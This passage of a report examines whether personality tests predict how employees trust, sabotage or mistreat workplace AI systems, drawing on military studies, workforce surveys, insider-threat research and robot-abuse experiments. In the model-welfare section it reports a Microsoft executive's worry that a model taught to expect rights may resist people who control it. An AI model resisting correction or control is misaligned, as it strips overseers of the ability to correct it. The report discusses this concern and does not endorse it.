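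There is more evidence about which groups show algorithm aversion. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2022 review in which older people and women tended to be more averse and better-educated people more accepting. It also cites other research in which subject experts were often more averse than non-experts. These findings don't help employers much, because choosing staff by age or sex is illegal in many countries and turning away experts would remove the people best able to spot real errors. Experts may also have less to gain from the advice, so some of their refusals could be reasonable.

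Experience doesn't always lead operators to distrust reliable machines along with unreliable ones. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulation in which experienced fighter pilots monitored four drones. One unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones. The pilots seem to have distrusted only the unreliable drone rather than rejecting all four.

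The system and the workplace also affect aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reviews research linking aversion to opaque models, emotional or subjective tasks and high-risk decisions. One well-known remedy is to let people adjust the algorithm's output. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. A manager could let the claims handler adjust the system's estimates without first testing anyone's personality.

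Colleagues also influence whether operators accept AI advice. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), going against the prevailing norm made people expect more regret, and using AI evoked more regret than relying on human advice. An operator who privately trusts a system may therefore reject its advice because they expect to regret a mistake made with AI more.

### Evidence from the armed forces

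Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, officers read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled military technology in a major war and rated their trust in each. Lushenko randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, including the system's precision, the number of civilians killed and the rules governing its use, to estimate how much each feature affected trust.

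| Change in the system | Effect on trust (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

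It made no significant difference whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had adopted it. Officers trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control with a person, so they weren't simply hostile to machines.

Because Lushenko assigned the features at random, the differences in trust can't be due to differences between officers. But Lushenko reports no personality measures, so the experiment can't show whether the system matters more than the person. It also measured what officers said about hypothetical systems. An officer who distrusts a weapon that kills many civilians is making a moral judgement rather than rejecting correct advice.

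The sample was also small. Lushenko describes it in a Modern War Institute article as a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers. In November 2023, nearly 500 officer cadets took a similar survey. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, especially when these contributed most to the mission. This shows that trust depends to some extent on the person, although the two groups differ in age, rank and experience. The senior officers' caution isn't necessarily rejection, since an inaccurate weapon deserves less trust.

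Okkonen, Laine and Andersson (2025), in *Interplay of Capability and Personality When Cooperating With Autonomy*, measured what people achieved. In May and June 2024, 431 conscripts, 27 officers and 37 reserve officer students from Finland's armoured brigade took part in 48 simulated battles. The defenders used unmanned ground vehicles in all but four battles. In half the scenarios, soldiers could talk directly to the vehicles' human operators. In the other half, they sent commands through a screen to what was supposedly an AI, played by hidden human operators.

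The user's score on a test of reflective thinking was the clearest predictor of how many enemy vehicles and soldiers a team hit. Such tests usually have questions with a tempting wrong answer, so people do well if they stop to check their first thought. Teams hit more vehicles when the user scored higher on agreeableness or neuroticism, and more infantry when the user scored higher on openness. The neuroticism result is surprising because the Air Force meta-analysis linked neuroticism to worse performance with automation. Conscientiousness came close to statistical significance but did not improve the predictions.

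At most about 100 of the study's 495 participants used the vehicles, since only up to five conscripts did so in each of the 20 groups. The study counted hits, so it can't show whether reflective people were better at accepting good suggestions, refusing bad ones or choosing where to send a vehicle. Chung and Yang gave their participants a similar reasoning test, and scores did not differ significantly between disbelievers and the rest.

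### How much comes from the person?

Disbelievers are the best evidence that some people distrust an AI before they use it. They started with little trust, and their number did not differ significantly between a detector with 62% accuracy and one with 70%. But those accuracies are close together and both rather low, and each participant used only one detector, in a single session with about half an hour of actual work. Nobody has shown that a disbeliever would distrust a better system, or even the same one a month later, so it is premature to call disbelief a trait.

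Some operators may reject correct AI advice because they prefer their own judgement to any advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people advice on screening X-ray images from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often failed to use good advice from either. An employer who saw only how they treated the automated aid could mistake this for a dislike of AI.

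In Lin's experiment, workload and conscientiousness had effects of similar size. On the weapon task, students under the heavier workload agreed with the aid about five percentage points less often than those under the lighter one. Some of that drop may reflect students running out of time, because under one of the two levels of automation a missed deadline counted as not relying on the aid. Under the heavier workload, a one-standard-deviation difference in conscientiousness went with a drop of about three points. Conscientiousness mattered only when the workload was heavy, so an employer could probably remove most of its effect by giving operators fewer tasks at once.

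## Who sabotages AI systems at work

In 2026 several business publications reported that nearly three in ten office workers were sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. The figure covers everything from tampering with data to using a better chatbot than the one the company bought, so it doesn't show how many workers damage AI systems on purpose. If nearly three in ten did, screening would be hopeless, because an employer would have to turn away almost a third of its applicants.

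Suppose an insurer introduces an AI system that drafts decisions on claims. A claims handler who dislikes it could respond in four ways:

- Open refusal: she tells her manager that she won't use it.
- Quiet non-use: she says nothing and goes on deciding claims by hand.
- Deliberately poor work: she uses the system but leaves out facts from the file, so that its drafts come out wrong.
- Active damage: she alters the figures that managers use to judge the system, or corrupts the records it learns from.

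Only the last two are clearly sabotage. Quiet non-use is harder to classify because it may come from habit, doubt about the system or a wish to make the trial fail. Open refusal can slow a project, but the manager knows about it.

### What the surveys counted

In a survey of 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives in the US and Europe, 29% of the employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Among Gen Z employees (born from about 1997), 44% did. Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, ran the survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence between December 2025 and January 2026 (Writer, 2026). Writer's announcement lists entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI as examples, but it doesn't include the wording of the question.

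The previous year's edition surveyed 800 employees and 800 executives. Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025) reproduces a follow-up question about the main reasons "you're working against your company's generative AI strategy" and breaks down the behaviour.

| What employees admitted in the 2025 edition | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% |
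| Using AI tools that their employer doesn't permit | 20% |
| Knowing of an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% |
| Tampering with performance metrics, producing poor output on purpose, refusing to use AI or refusing training | about 10% |
| Any sabotage, according to Writer | 31% |

It is unclear whether the 10% applies to each of the four acts in its row or to all of them together. Either way, the acts that most resemble sabotage are much rarer than the headline suggests. If the 31% includes everyone who admitted to at least one item, then 27% of employees had put company information into an unapproved tool, and only 4% are counted solely for other acts.

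Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 29% of employees admitted sabotage, but 35% had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. Writer's first example of sabotage is almost the same act, so the 29% can't be a simple count of employees who did such things. Some who entered proprietary information presumably didn't think of it as sabotage, so the figure partly depends on how people label their own behaviour.

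Employees who paste a customer's file into a public chatbot can do serious harm, but they usually want to use AI. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 574 people in Australia and found that 86% of those expected to use AI at work also used personal AI tools, to save time or handle more complex tasks. Most of them already had tools from their employer. An employer that treats unapproved use of personal tools as sabotage could screen out the employees who are keenest to use AI.

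The survey also included only employees who already used generative AI at work. This excluded anyone who refused it completely, including some of the people an employer might worry about most, so the survey is a poor guide to how common open refusal is.

There is also little sign that sabotage is spreading. The total was 31% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?* (Smith, 2026) nonetheless cites the 2026 figure as a sign that the consequences of poor training are escalating.

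The age gap is more convincing. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* reports that in the 2025 edition, 41% of Millennials and Gen Z admitted sabotage, compared with 23% of older employees. For 2026, Writer's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) describes a sample that was 20% Gen Z, including executives. About 25% of employees older than Gen Z admitted sabotage if Gen Z was as common among executives as among employees, or about 19% if no executives were Gen Z. Either figure would leave a gap of around 20 percentage points. But age is not a personality trait, and younger employees may have less secure jobs, use more AI tools or be more willing to admit breaking rules.

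### Reports from Gartner and TELUS Health

*47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail* (Blake, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 11,838 workers in 40 countries, in which 47% of those expected to use AI were actively resisting it. Blake does not explain what Gartner counted as resistance, and describes the results as quiet non-adoption and informal workarounds. The 47% therefore can't be compared with Writer's 29%, and is weak evidence of deliberate damage.

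Gartner's explanation seems to have changed. In December 2025, Gartner (2025) blamed executives for rushing, rather than workers for resisting, when explaining why AI added so little value. In its survey of 2,986 employees, 65% were excited about using AI at work, and 37% didn't use AI that was available to them because their co-workers weren't using it. Those 37% are an example of people who quietly don't use AI but aren't hostile to it. A personality test would probably miss them, because the cause is their co-workers' behavior.

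By late November 2026, Gartner was describing sabotage as a new business risk. The Korean news report *“일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요”... 전세계 직장인들 사이서 확산 중인 ‘AI 사보타주’* (이, 2026) lists Gartner's three types. Some employees pretend to be bad at using AI and keep working as before. Others secretly use unapproved tools. A third group distorts instructions to the AI or withholds data to make its output worse. Gartner predicts that because of such resistance, companies will fail to recover about half of their AI spending by 2028. Only the third type resembles the claims handler who leaves facts out of the file.

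TELUS Health sells health and wellbeing services to employers. At an event in Sydney in September 2026, its Asia-Pacific head, Jamie MacLennan, said the company's research was finding "a significant number" of staff who actively sabotaged AI strategies. Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026) reports that MacLennan blamed poor communication, especially with younger staff who keep hearing that AI will take their jobs. TELUS Health gave no percentage or definition, so the remark is little use for estimating a base rate.

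A retail data analyst quoted by Workplace Insight said they had rarely seen outright sabotage. More often, teams underused AI features, went back to manual methods or ignored recommendations without giving a clear reason. This is one person's impression, but it matches the breakdown in the 2025 survey more closely than the headline does.

### When resistance is reasonable

Employees who admitted sabotage in the 2026 survey gave several reasons. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 30% feared losing their job, 28% worried about security, 26% thought AI reduced their value or creativity, and 26% blamed a badly executed company strategy. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* reports that 20% said the tools added to their workload.

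Their employers had given them some reason to worry. In the same survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use AI, and 75% admitted that their company's AI strategy was more for show than for guidance. Writer itself calls resistance "the rational response" when executives resort to threats. Charles Radclyffe, a software company founder quoted by ITPro, similarly thinks that if people avoid a tool or use something else, managers should ask whether the technology is unfit for the job or the incentives are wrong.

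Everyone making this argument has a commercial interest, and people who break rules tend to describe their own motives favourably. Some of the stated reasons also explain the behaviour poorly. Worry about the security of AI is a good reason to refuse to use it, but not to paste company records into a public chatbot.

Still, the argument holds for much of what these surveys count. An overseer who openly refuses to use a diagnostic system because it keeps missing fractures is doing the job well, and a test that screened out people likely to refuse would exclude that overseer too. The argument is much weaker for covert damage. If the same overseer falsified the system's error log, managers would lose the information they needed to judge the complaint, and a patient might be harmed in the meantime.

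Some workers in South Korea resist AI openly. 이 cites a survey of 169 union members at the National Health Insurance Service's call centre, in which 78.1% said they tended to refuse demands to use AI and 88.8% expected it to eliminate their jobs. A few people with difficult personalities can't account for refusal on that scale. In November 2026 the country's metalworkers' union and employers signed an agreement under which companies must tell the union before using AI in production or personnel management. If the union asks, the two sides must examine the effects and agree on protections for jobs, training, safety and personal data before the company introduces the AI. This gives worried employees an alternative to sabotage, whatever their personalities.

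### Job insecurity and withheld knowledge

An employee can also undermine an AI project by keeping quiet. Many workplace systems depend on what experienced staff know, such as which routine-looking claims are usually fraudulent. If staff don't share this with the people building the system, it will make mistakes that nobody can trace to sabotage.

Psychologists call this knowledge hiding, which means deliberately withholding knowledge that someone has asked for. *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (Connelly, Zweig and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three forms: giving a vague or misleading answer, pretending not to know, and explaining why the information can't be shared. Pretending to be bad at AI, as the employees Gartner describes do, closely resembles the second form. Other workers exaggerate their AI skills, as nearly one in three Canadian workers admitted in a 2026 report that Smith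 cites. An employer therefore can't take a worker's claim to be good or bad at AI at face value.

Job insecurity is an obvious motive, since people who think only their knowledge protects their job have little reason to share it. Serenko and Bontis (2016), in *Understanding Counterproductive Knowledge Behavior*, surveyed 691 employees of North American credit unions and found that those who felt less secure in their jobs hid more knowledge from colleagues. But the survey doesn't establish that insecurity was the cause. People who hide knowledge might fall out with colleagues and then feel insecure, or a bad manager could cause both.

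These employees withheld knowledge from one another, not from an AI system. The motive might be stronger when the knowledge will train a replacement, or weaker because people hide things from a colleague partly out of distrust of that colleague. Job insecurity also depends heavily on the employer's plans. Someone who shares everything in a secure job may stop after hearing that the department will close, and a test taken at hiring would not have measured that fear.

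### Personality and misconduct at work

No published study appears to have measured people's traits and then observed who sabotaged an AI system. Aram Arslanian, a leadership consultant quoted by Smith, says that some employees are "detractors" who sow chaos "for all sorts of psychological reasons" and probably shouldn't be in the organisation. Arslanian doesn't say how to identify them in advance.

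The nearest evidence concerns counterproductive work behaviour, deliberate acts that harm an employer or its staff, such as theft, false sick leave or bullying. In *Interpersonal Deviance, Organizational Deviance, and Their Common Correlates*, Berry, Ones and Sackett (2007) pooled studies of the Big Five personality traits and separated misconduct against the organisation from misconduct against other people.

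| Trait | Correlation with misconduct against the organisation | Correlation with misconduct against people |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −.42 | −.23 |
| Agreeableness | −.32 | −.46 |
| Neuroticism | .23 | .24 |
| Extraversion | −.09 | .02 |
| Openness | −.04 | −.09 |

Sabotaging an AI system is presumably closer to the first kind of misconduct, which would make conscientiousness the best predictor. With a correlation of −.42, roughly 64 of every 100 people in the less conscientious half would misbehave more than the median. This correlation is stronger than almost any personality result from pilot selection. However, Berry and colleagues corrected their figures for unreliable measurement, so a real questionnaire would predict misconduct less accurately. Many of the studies also asked people to report their own misconduct, and people who admit to being careless may be readier to admit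 to breaking rules, which could inflate the correlation.

If Lin's drone experiment is a guide, an employer who selected conscientious people to prevent sabotage might also get slightly more rejection.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined earlier research on the dark triad, which is the dark tetrad without everyday sadism. Narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance, had a corrected correlation of .43 with counterproductive behaviour. The correlation was .25 for Machiavellianism, a cynical readiness to manipulate others, and only .07 for psychopathy, a combination of callousness and impulsiveness.

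The low figure for psychopathy is surprising. Perhaps employers have already dismissed the worst offenders, or callous people are less honest about what they did. The high figure for narcissism is hard to apply to AI. A narcissistic radiologist might undermine a system that threatens their status, or might promote it enthusiastically if it brought them attention. Nobody has tested which is more common.

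### Integrity tests

Employers can already buy tests intended to predict misconduct. Overt integrity tests ask directly about dishonesty, such as whether the applicant has ever stolen and whether most people would steal if they could get away with it. Other tests look more like ordinary personality questionnaires and ask about traits such as dependability and risk-taking.

Estimates of how well integrity tests work vary considerably. In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) combined 665 validity coefficients and found a corrected average of .47 for counterproductive behaviour. The companies that sell the tests produced much of the research, and many of those studies never appeared in a journal. Critics worried that these companies would share good results more readily than bad ones.

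Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence again in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, with stricter rules for including studies. Across their 104 studies, test scores correlated on average .26 with counterproductive behaviour, or .32 after correcting for unreliable measurement of the behaviour. The corrected correlation with job performance was .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in studies by other researchers. That gap is a reason to be suspicious of the publishers' results, but it concerns general performance rather than misconduct. Ones and colleagues replied the same year that the stricter rules excluded too much evidence, and maintained that the tests predict misconduct well.

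For an employer, it matters more how researchers found out about the misconduct:

| Source of information about misconduct | Corrected correlation with integrity tests | People in the worse-scoring half who misbehave more than the median |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own report | .42 | 64 in 100 |
| Employment records | .15 | 55 in 100 |
| Other people's reports | .11 | 54 in 100 |

(The last column uses the formula from the first section, and is rough because most people commit little serious misconduct.)

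Employment records and colleagues' reports miss misconduct that employees hide, which lowers the correlation. Self-reports capture more of it, but their correlation may be too high because people who are frank about their past on the test are probably also frank about their misconduct. The true value may well lie between .11 and .42, a range too wide to show whether the test would be useful.

Sabotage of an AI system also differs from most of what integrity tests are designed to predict, such as expenses fraud, which people commit for money and know is dishonest. An employee who spoils the trial of an AI system may believe that the system is unsafe or that colleagues will lose their jobs. That employee may never have stolen anything, and so could honestly give excellent answers on an integrity test. The tests would probably do better with people who tamper with performance figures out of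 laziness or spite, but nobody knows what share of saboteurs such people make up.

### Reliability programmes and insider-threat research

Armed forces and intelligence agencies face a similar problem with much higher stakes, and they usually consider more than a single trait score. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, for example, covers people who work with nuclear weapons. Officials examine candidates' backgrounds, medical histories and personnel records and interview them before certifying them. Supervisors and medical staff then keep watching for signs such as heavy drinking or severe stress, and can suspend someone from nuclear duties while they investigate.

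Insider-threat researchers study employees and contractors who use their access to harm an organisation. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a sequence in which a person with certain predispositions comes under stress and behaves in worrying ways, and the organisation responds poorly. For example, a claims handler with a history of grudges might hear that a new AI system will halve her team. She sends furious messages and asks for access to files she doesn't need. Her manager either ignores this or threatens to dismiss her, and she deletes the system's training records.

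Under this model, an employer has several chances to intervene, and only one comes before hiring. The manager could explain what will happen to the team, take the messages seriously or restrict access to the records. An employer that announces it will dismiss anyone who doesn't adopt AI may itself be causing the stress.

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), the closest research on real computer sabotage, supports this emphasis on events. It examined 49 people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems or data. Most acted after something went wrong at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute, and most had already behaved in ways that worried others. The saboteurs did not fit a single profile.

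The researchers studied only people who had committed sabotage. To measure how well a grievance or a furious email predicts sabotage, they would also need to know how many other employees had the same grievance or sent a similar email but did no damage. Without that comparison, they can't calculate a validity coefficient like those for personality or integrity tests. Serious sabotage is much rarer than anger at work, so most people who match the warning signs will probably be harmless.

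It is also hard to tell how well the nuclear programme works. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) showed that the US military had removed thousands of people from nuclear weapons duties in some years, with drug and alcohol abuse among the common reasons. The removals show that the programme finds people with problems, but not how many of them would have misused a weapon, since they no longer had access to one. An insurer could learn more than the military can by assessing employees at the start of an AI trial, leaving them all in their posts and later comparing their scores with confirmed tampering. It would need backups of the records, and probably thousands of employees to find enough cases.

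## Who mistreats AI systems

Saboteurs usually want something, such as a failed trial or more job security, but people who mistreat an AI system may have no further purpose. Suppose a claims handler decides every file correctly, then spends ten minutes each afternoon typing insults at the AI system that drafted the decisions. The insults don't make the drafts worse or harm any customer. Her employer would need some other reason to object, and evidence that a test could have identified her before she was hired.

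### Why an employer might object

The damage that robot abuse can cause is reason enough to take it seriously. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) point out in *The morality of abusing a robot* that abuse can wreck the machine and endanger the abuser, bystanders and whoever uses the robot next.

Watching someone mistreat an AI system may also upset coworkers. In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues showed 417 people, mostly young adults, an 11-second video of a man shoving a victim against a table, then suffocating it with a plastic bag and a rope. Some saw a human victim and others a small humanoid robot. The robot video also distressed people, but less than the human one.

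A third possible reason is that cruelty wrongs the AI system itself. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases, where users are cruel repeatedly and for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing are exempt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) gives the start date as 12 November.

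The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) notes that the policy does not explicitly cite "model welfare", the idea that developers should look after their models' interests in case they have any. But Anthropic writes in the constitution it uses to train Claude that it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally.

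Three weeks before the ban, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, had attacked that position in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He thinks consciousness very likely requires a living body and sees no evidence that AI is conscious. He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because a model trained on a text that describes its moral status as uncertain will naturally express uncertainty, which proves nothing. He worries most that a model that has learned to expect rights may resist people who try to control it. When a podcast host asked whether Microsoft would ever protect its AI's feelings as Anthropic does, he replied, "Not while I'm around", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

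The circularity argument is a good reason to ignore what Claude says about its own feelings, but it doesn't show that Claude has none. The argument about control concerns what developers tell models in training, whereas the ban covers how users behave. An employer could therefore forbid cruelty to AI at work and still agree with Suleyman about everything else. If there is a small chance that AI systems can suffer, a ban on pointless cruelty looks like a precaution with little downside. Suleyman would probably answer that the downside isn't small if models learn from the ban to act as if they were owed protection.

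The exemption for testing matters for overseers. When engineers at the robot maker Boston Dynamics kicked a four-legged robot to demonstrate its balance, many people who saw the video thought this was abusive. An overseer who probes an AI system for weaknesses may type things that look just as bad in a log, so an employer who searched transcripts for abuse could accuse its most diligent testers.

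### People who hurt robots under orders

*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. In the original, an experimenter told people to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks, which were fake. Bartneck and Hu had 20 students and staff at a Dutch university teach word pairs to a robot and raise the shock by 15 volts after every mistake. The robot shook its arms, begged them to stop and said its circuits couldn't handle the voltage. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

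| Learner | People who gave the maximum 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Robot (Bartneck and Hu) | 20 of 20 |
| Virtual character (Slater and colleagues, 2006) | 17 of 20 |
| Person in the same room (Milgram) | 40% |

These groups come from different countries and decades, so the comparison is rough. But all 20 people in the robot experiment continued to the end, so no trait could have predicted who would. The true share among similar people is probably at least 83%, and a selection test isn't useful when nearly everyone shows the behaviour.

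In a second experiment, 25 students used a flashlight to guide a small crawling robot, which followed the light either well or badly. After three minutes, a computer always declared that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter then gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot. All 25 robots were damaged, and the "stupid" ones took about three times as many blows as the "smart" ones. A statistical model using the damage and the number of blows classified the robots as "smart" or "stupid" with 76% accuracy, compared with 56% for guessing "smart" every time.

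Several students said they disliked doing it, and almost all of those on the surviving videos giggled or laughed. Hesitation times might have been a better guide to individual differences than the damage was, but a camera fault lost the sound for two-thirds of the students.

Neither experiment measured personality. Bartneck, writing with Keijsers, later conceded that the hammer experiment may have measured obedience rather than abuse. The lesson for employers concerns managers more than recruits, because staff will probably damage a machine if someone in authority insists, even if they feel bad about it.

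### Condemning abuse and committing it

People readily condemn the abuse of robots. Bartneck and Keijsers showed 127 participants 14 clips each of people tormenting either an actor or a robot. A video studio had made the robot version by replacing the actor with a computer-generated robot, so the abuse was identical in both. On average, participants who saw the robot judged the abuse no more acceptable than those who saw the actor. With only 59 people in one group and 68 in the other, though, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

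Researchers in New Zealand examined whether believing that a robot has a mind makes people treat it better. In an online experiment, 193 people read about someone mistreating a robot. They condemned the mistreatment slightly more, by about 0.3 standard deviations, if they had read that the robot could think and feel. The researchers then had 67 people spend ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized companion robot. Those who had read that Vector had these abilities again condemned mistreatment more, by about half a standard deviation.

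The researchers told participants that they would display a review of Vector next to it at a public open day, and each participant chose the review. Some of the reviews were condescending. People who had read that Vector had a mind were not significantly less likely to choose a condescending review. More surprisingly, people who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to choose one. If half the people with a given condemnation score did so, about three-quarters of those scoring one point higher on the five-point scale would.

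This last result came from an unplanned analysis, and a condescending review is a very mild form of cruelty. All the reviews were positive overall, so people who had grown fond of Vector may have found the condescending ones affectionate. Still, it would be rash to assume that applicants who say they disapprove of abusing AI will behave better.

When researchers interviewed children who had abused a humanoid robot in a shopping mall, most said it was more like a human than a machine. About half thought it could perceive what was going on around it, which may have made abusing it more fun.

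### When a robot cries

Visible distress may protect a robot better than a description of its mind does. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She asked people to shake a robot, which sometimes made pitiful sounds or widened its eyes. People felt guiltier when it reacted. In another experiment, they could choose between shaking the robot and doing a boring task. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot cried out.

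Results from other experiments on emotional robots differ. In one, participants who watched someone abuse a small robot during a game were, if anything, slightly more likely to object when the robot had shown no emotion beforehand. Crying out during the abuse may work because it makes the abuser feel responsible, whereas a cheerful personality earlier in the game does not.

Wieringa's choice task also suggests that people may mistreat robots for personal gain. Those who shake a silent robot to get out of a boring task aren't necessarily cruel, since they gain something and see no victim. A doctoral student at Temple University found a similar pattern in four experiments, completed in 2025, on violence towards a food-delivery robot. Participants were more willing to attack the robot for gain (roughly, to steal the meal inside) than for moral reasons (because they thought the robot deserved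 it).

In those experiments, making the robot seem more humanlike did not reduce aggression, and telling people that such robots displace workers did not affect it. The second result is some evidence against the common explanation that people attack robots because they fear for their jobs, although reading about somebody else losing a job is much less upsetting than losing one's own.

The student also measured dehumanization, which means denying someone the qualities that make a person fully human. The idea can apply to robots because people credit them with human qualities to very different degrees. Across the experiments, dehumanization consistently helped make harm seem normal. But a questionnaire on people's general tendency to dehumanize, the Humanity Inventory, gave inconsistent results, which offer little evidence that this tendency is a stable trait. As with trust in AI, the general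 questionnaire is the only kind an employer can give before hiring, but it seems to be the weaker guide.

### From insects to machines

Everyday sadism is the enjoyment of cruelty among ordinary people, as opposed to criminals or psychiatric patients. It belongs to the dark tetrad along with narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which have already been linked to misconduct at work. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* reports two laboratory studies that tested whether sadism questionnaires predict actual cruelty. In the first, people who scored high on sadism were more likely to volunteer to kill bugs. In the second, sadism and the other dark traits all predicted who would hurt an innocent person when it was easy, but only sadists were willing to work for the chance to do so.

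If the same applied to AI, swearing at a chatbot would resemble the easy case, since it takes a second and nobody retaliates. Any of the dark traits might then predict it, and so might having a bad day. Sustained cruelty with no purpose, which Anthropic bans, takes time and effort and gains the user nothing, so it more closely resembles the harm that only sadists would work to inflict.

But findings about bugs may not apply to machines. Bugs can die and people can feel pain, but people disagree about whether chatbots feel anything. In a 2024 University of Waterloo survey of 300 people in the US, cited by TechSpot, 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. A sadist who thinks a machine feels nothing may find mistreating it dull. If so, sadists would leave silent machines alone and be drawn to those that seem to suffer, the reverse of what most people did in Wieringa's experiment.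 Researchers could test this by giving people a sadism questionnaire and, some weeks later, a choice between doing a boring task and shaking a crying robot. If a pleasant task replaced the boring one, a sadist should keep shaking the robot, while someone who only wanted to avoid boredom should stop.

In a study by Garcia Goo and colleagues, people watched an 11-second video of abuse. Viewers who scored higher on hostile sexism, or on social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others), were more likely to find the abuse funny and felt less sympathy for the victim, even though they thought the victim was more capable of feeling pain. This hints that apparent pain doesn't deter everyone. However, the correlations combine people who saw a human victim with people who saw a robot, so they may not reflect reactions to robots in particular. Laughing at a video is also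 very different from abusing a machine at work.

### Does rudeness to an AI predict anything else?

An employer who doesn't care about insults to a chatbot might still take them as a sign of a bad overseer. The robots in these experiments gave no advice, so the experiments didn't test whether people who mistreat a machine also misjudge its output. Rudeness may be a poor guide to this, since people often swear at a machine because it has made a mistake.

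Suppose the three operators from the earlier example, who each judged 100 cases with an AI system that was right in 80, swear at every answer they reject. Operator A accepts everything, so he never swears and makes 80 correct decisions. Operator B swears 46 times and makes 66 correct decisions. Operator C swears 18 times, 14 of them at wrong answers, and makes 90 correct decisions. An employer who chose the politest operator, A, would pass over the most accurate one, C. Swearing at right answers would be a better warning sign than swearing in general, but an employer who knows which answers were right can score the decisions directly.

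People treat robots and humans differently, which weakens the argument that rudeness to AI reveals how someone treats people. The argument is appealing because people seem to judge the abuse of robots and humans by similar standards. But all 20 of the Dutch participants gave the robot the maximum shock, and if they were comparable to Milgram's participants, at least three in five of them would have stopped sooner for a human being. A test that inferred cruelty to people from cruelty to robots would therefore have misclassified most of them.

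Bartneck and Keijsers also raise the possibility that abusing robots encourages people to treat humans the same way. If it does, that is a reason to prohibit the abuse for everyone, not to give operators personality tests. To learn how an operator treats colleagues, an employer would do better to ask those colleagues.

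## Setting a cut-off when the feared act is rare

A test score affects a candidate only once the employer sets a cut-off, the score beyond which it treats candidates differently. How often the cut-off picks out the right people depends on both the test's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of candidates who would commit the feared act.

### One test, two base rates

Suppose a company has 10,000 operators, of whom 10 would commit sabotage. It gives them all a test that catches 80% of saboteurs and clears 95% of everyone else. The test flags 8 saboteurs and misses 2. It also flags 5% of the other 9,990 operators, which is about 500 people, so under 2% of those flagged would ever sabotage anything.

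Now suppose the company uses an equally accurate test to look for over-reliance among 1,000 candidates, 30% of whom would over-rely on AI. The test flags 240 of these 300 candidates and 35 of the other 700, so this time 87% of the flags are right.

The test flags 80% of the people it should and 5% of the people it shouldn't, so in both cases a flag multiplies the odds by 16. The odds that an operator is a saboteur start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them only to 16 to 999. The odds that a candidate is over-reliant start at 3 to 7 and rise to 48 to 7. For half of the test's flags to be right, about 6% of the group would have to be people it should flag. With one saboteur per 1,000 operators, the company could reach that level with a test that caught 80% of saboteurs only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent operator in 1,250.

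Both base rates are invented. Over-reliance is also a matter of degree, so an employer would first have to decide how many of the AI's wrong answers a person may accept before counting as over-reliant. With a more lenient standard, over-reliance would be rarer and a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

Nobody has shown that any trait questionnaire for operators, pilots or workplace misconduct is nearly this accurate. In the over-reliance example, the correlation between being flagged and over-relying is .77. The highest average correlation in the Air Force meta-analysis was .52, for spatial ability.

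### The same sum with a realistic test

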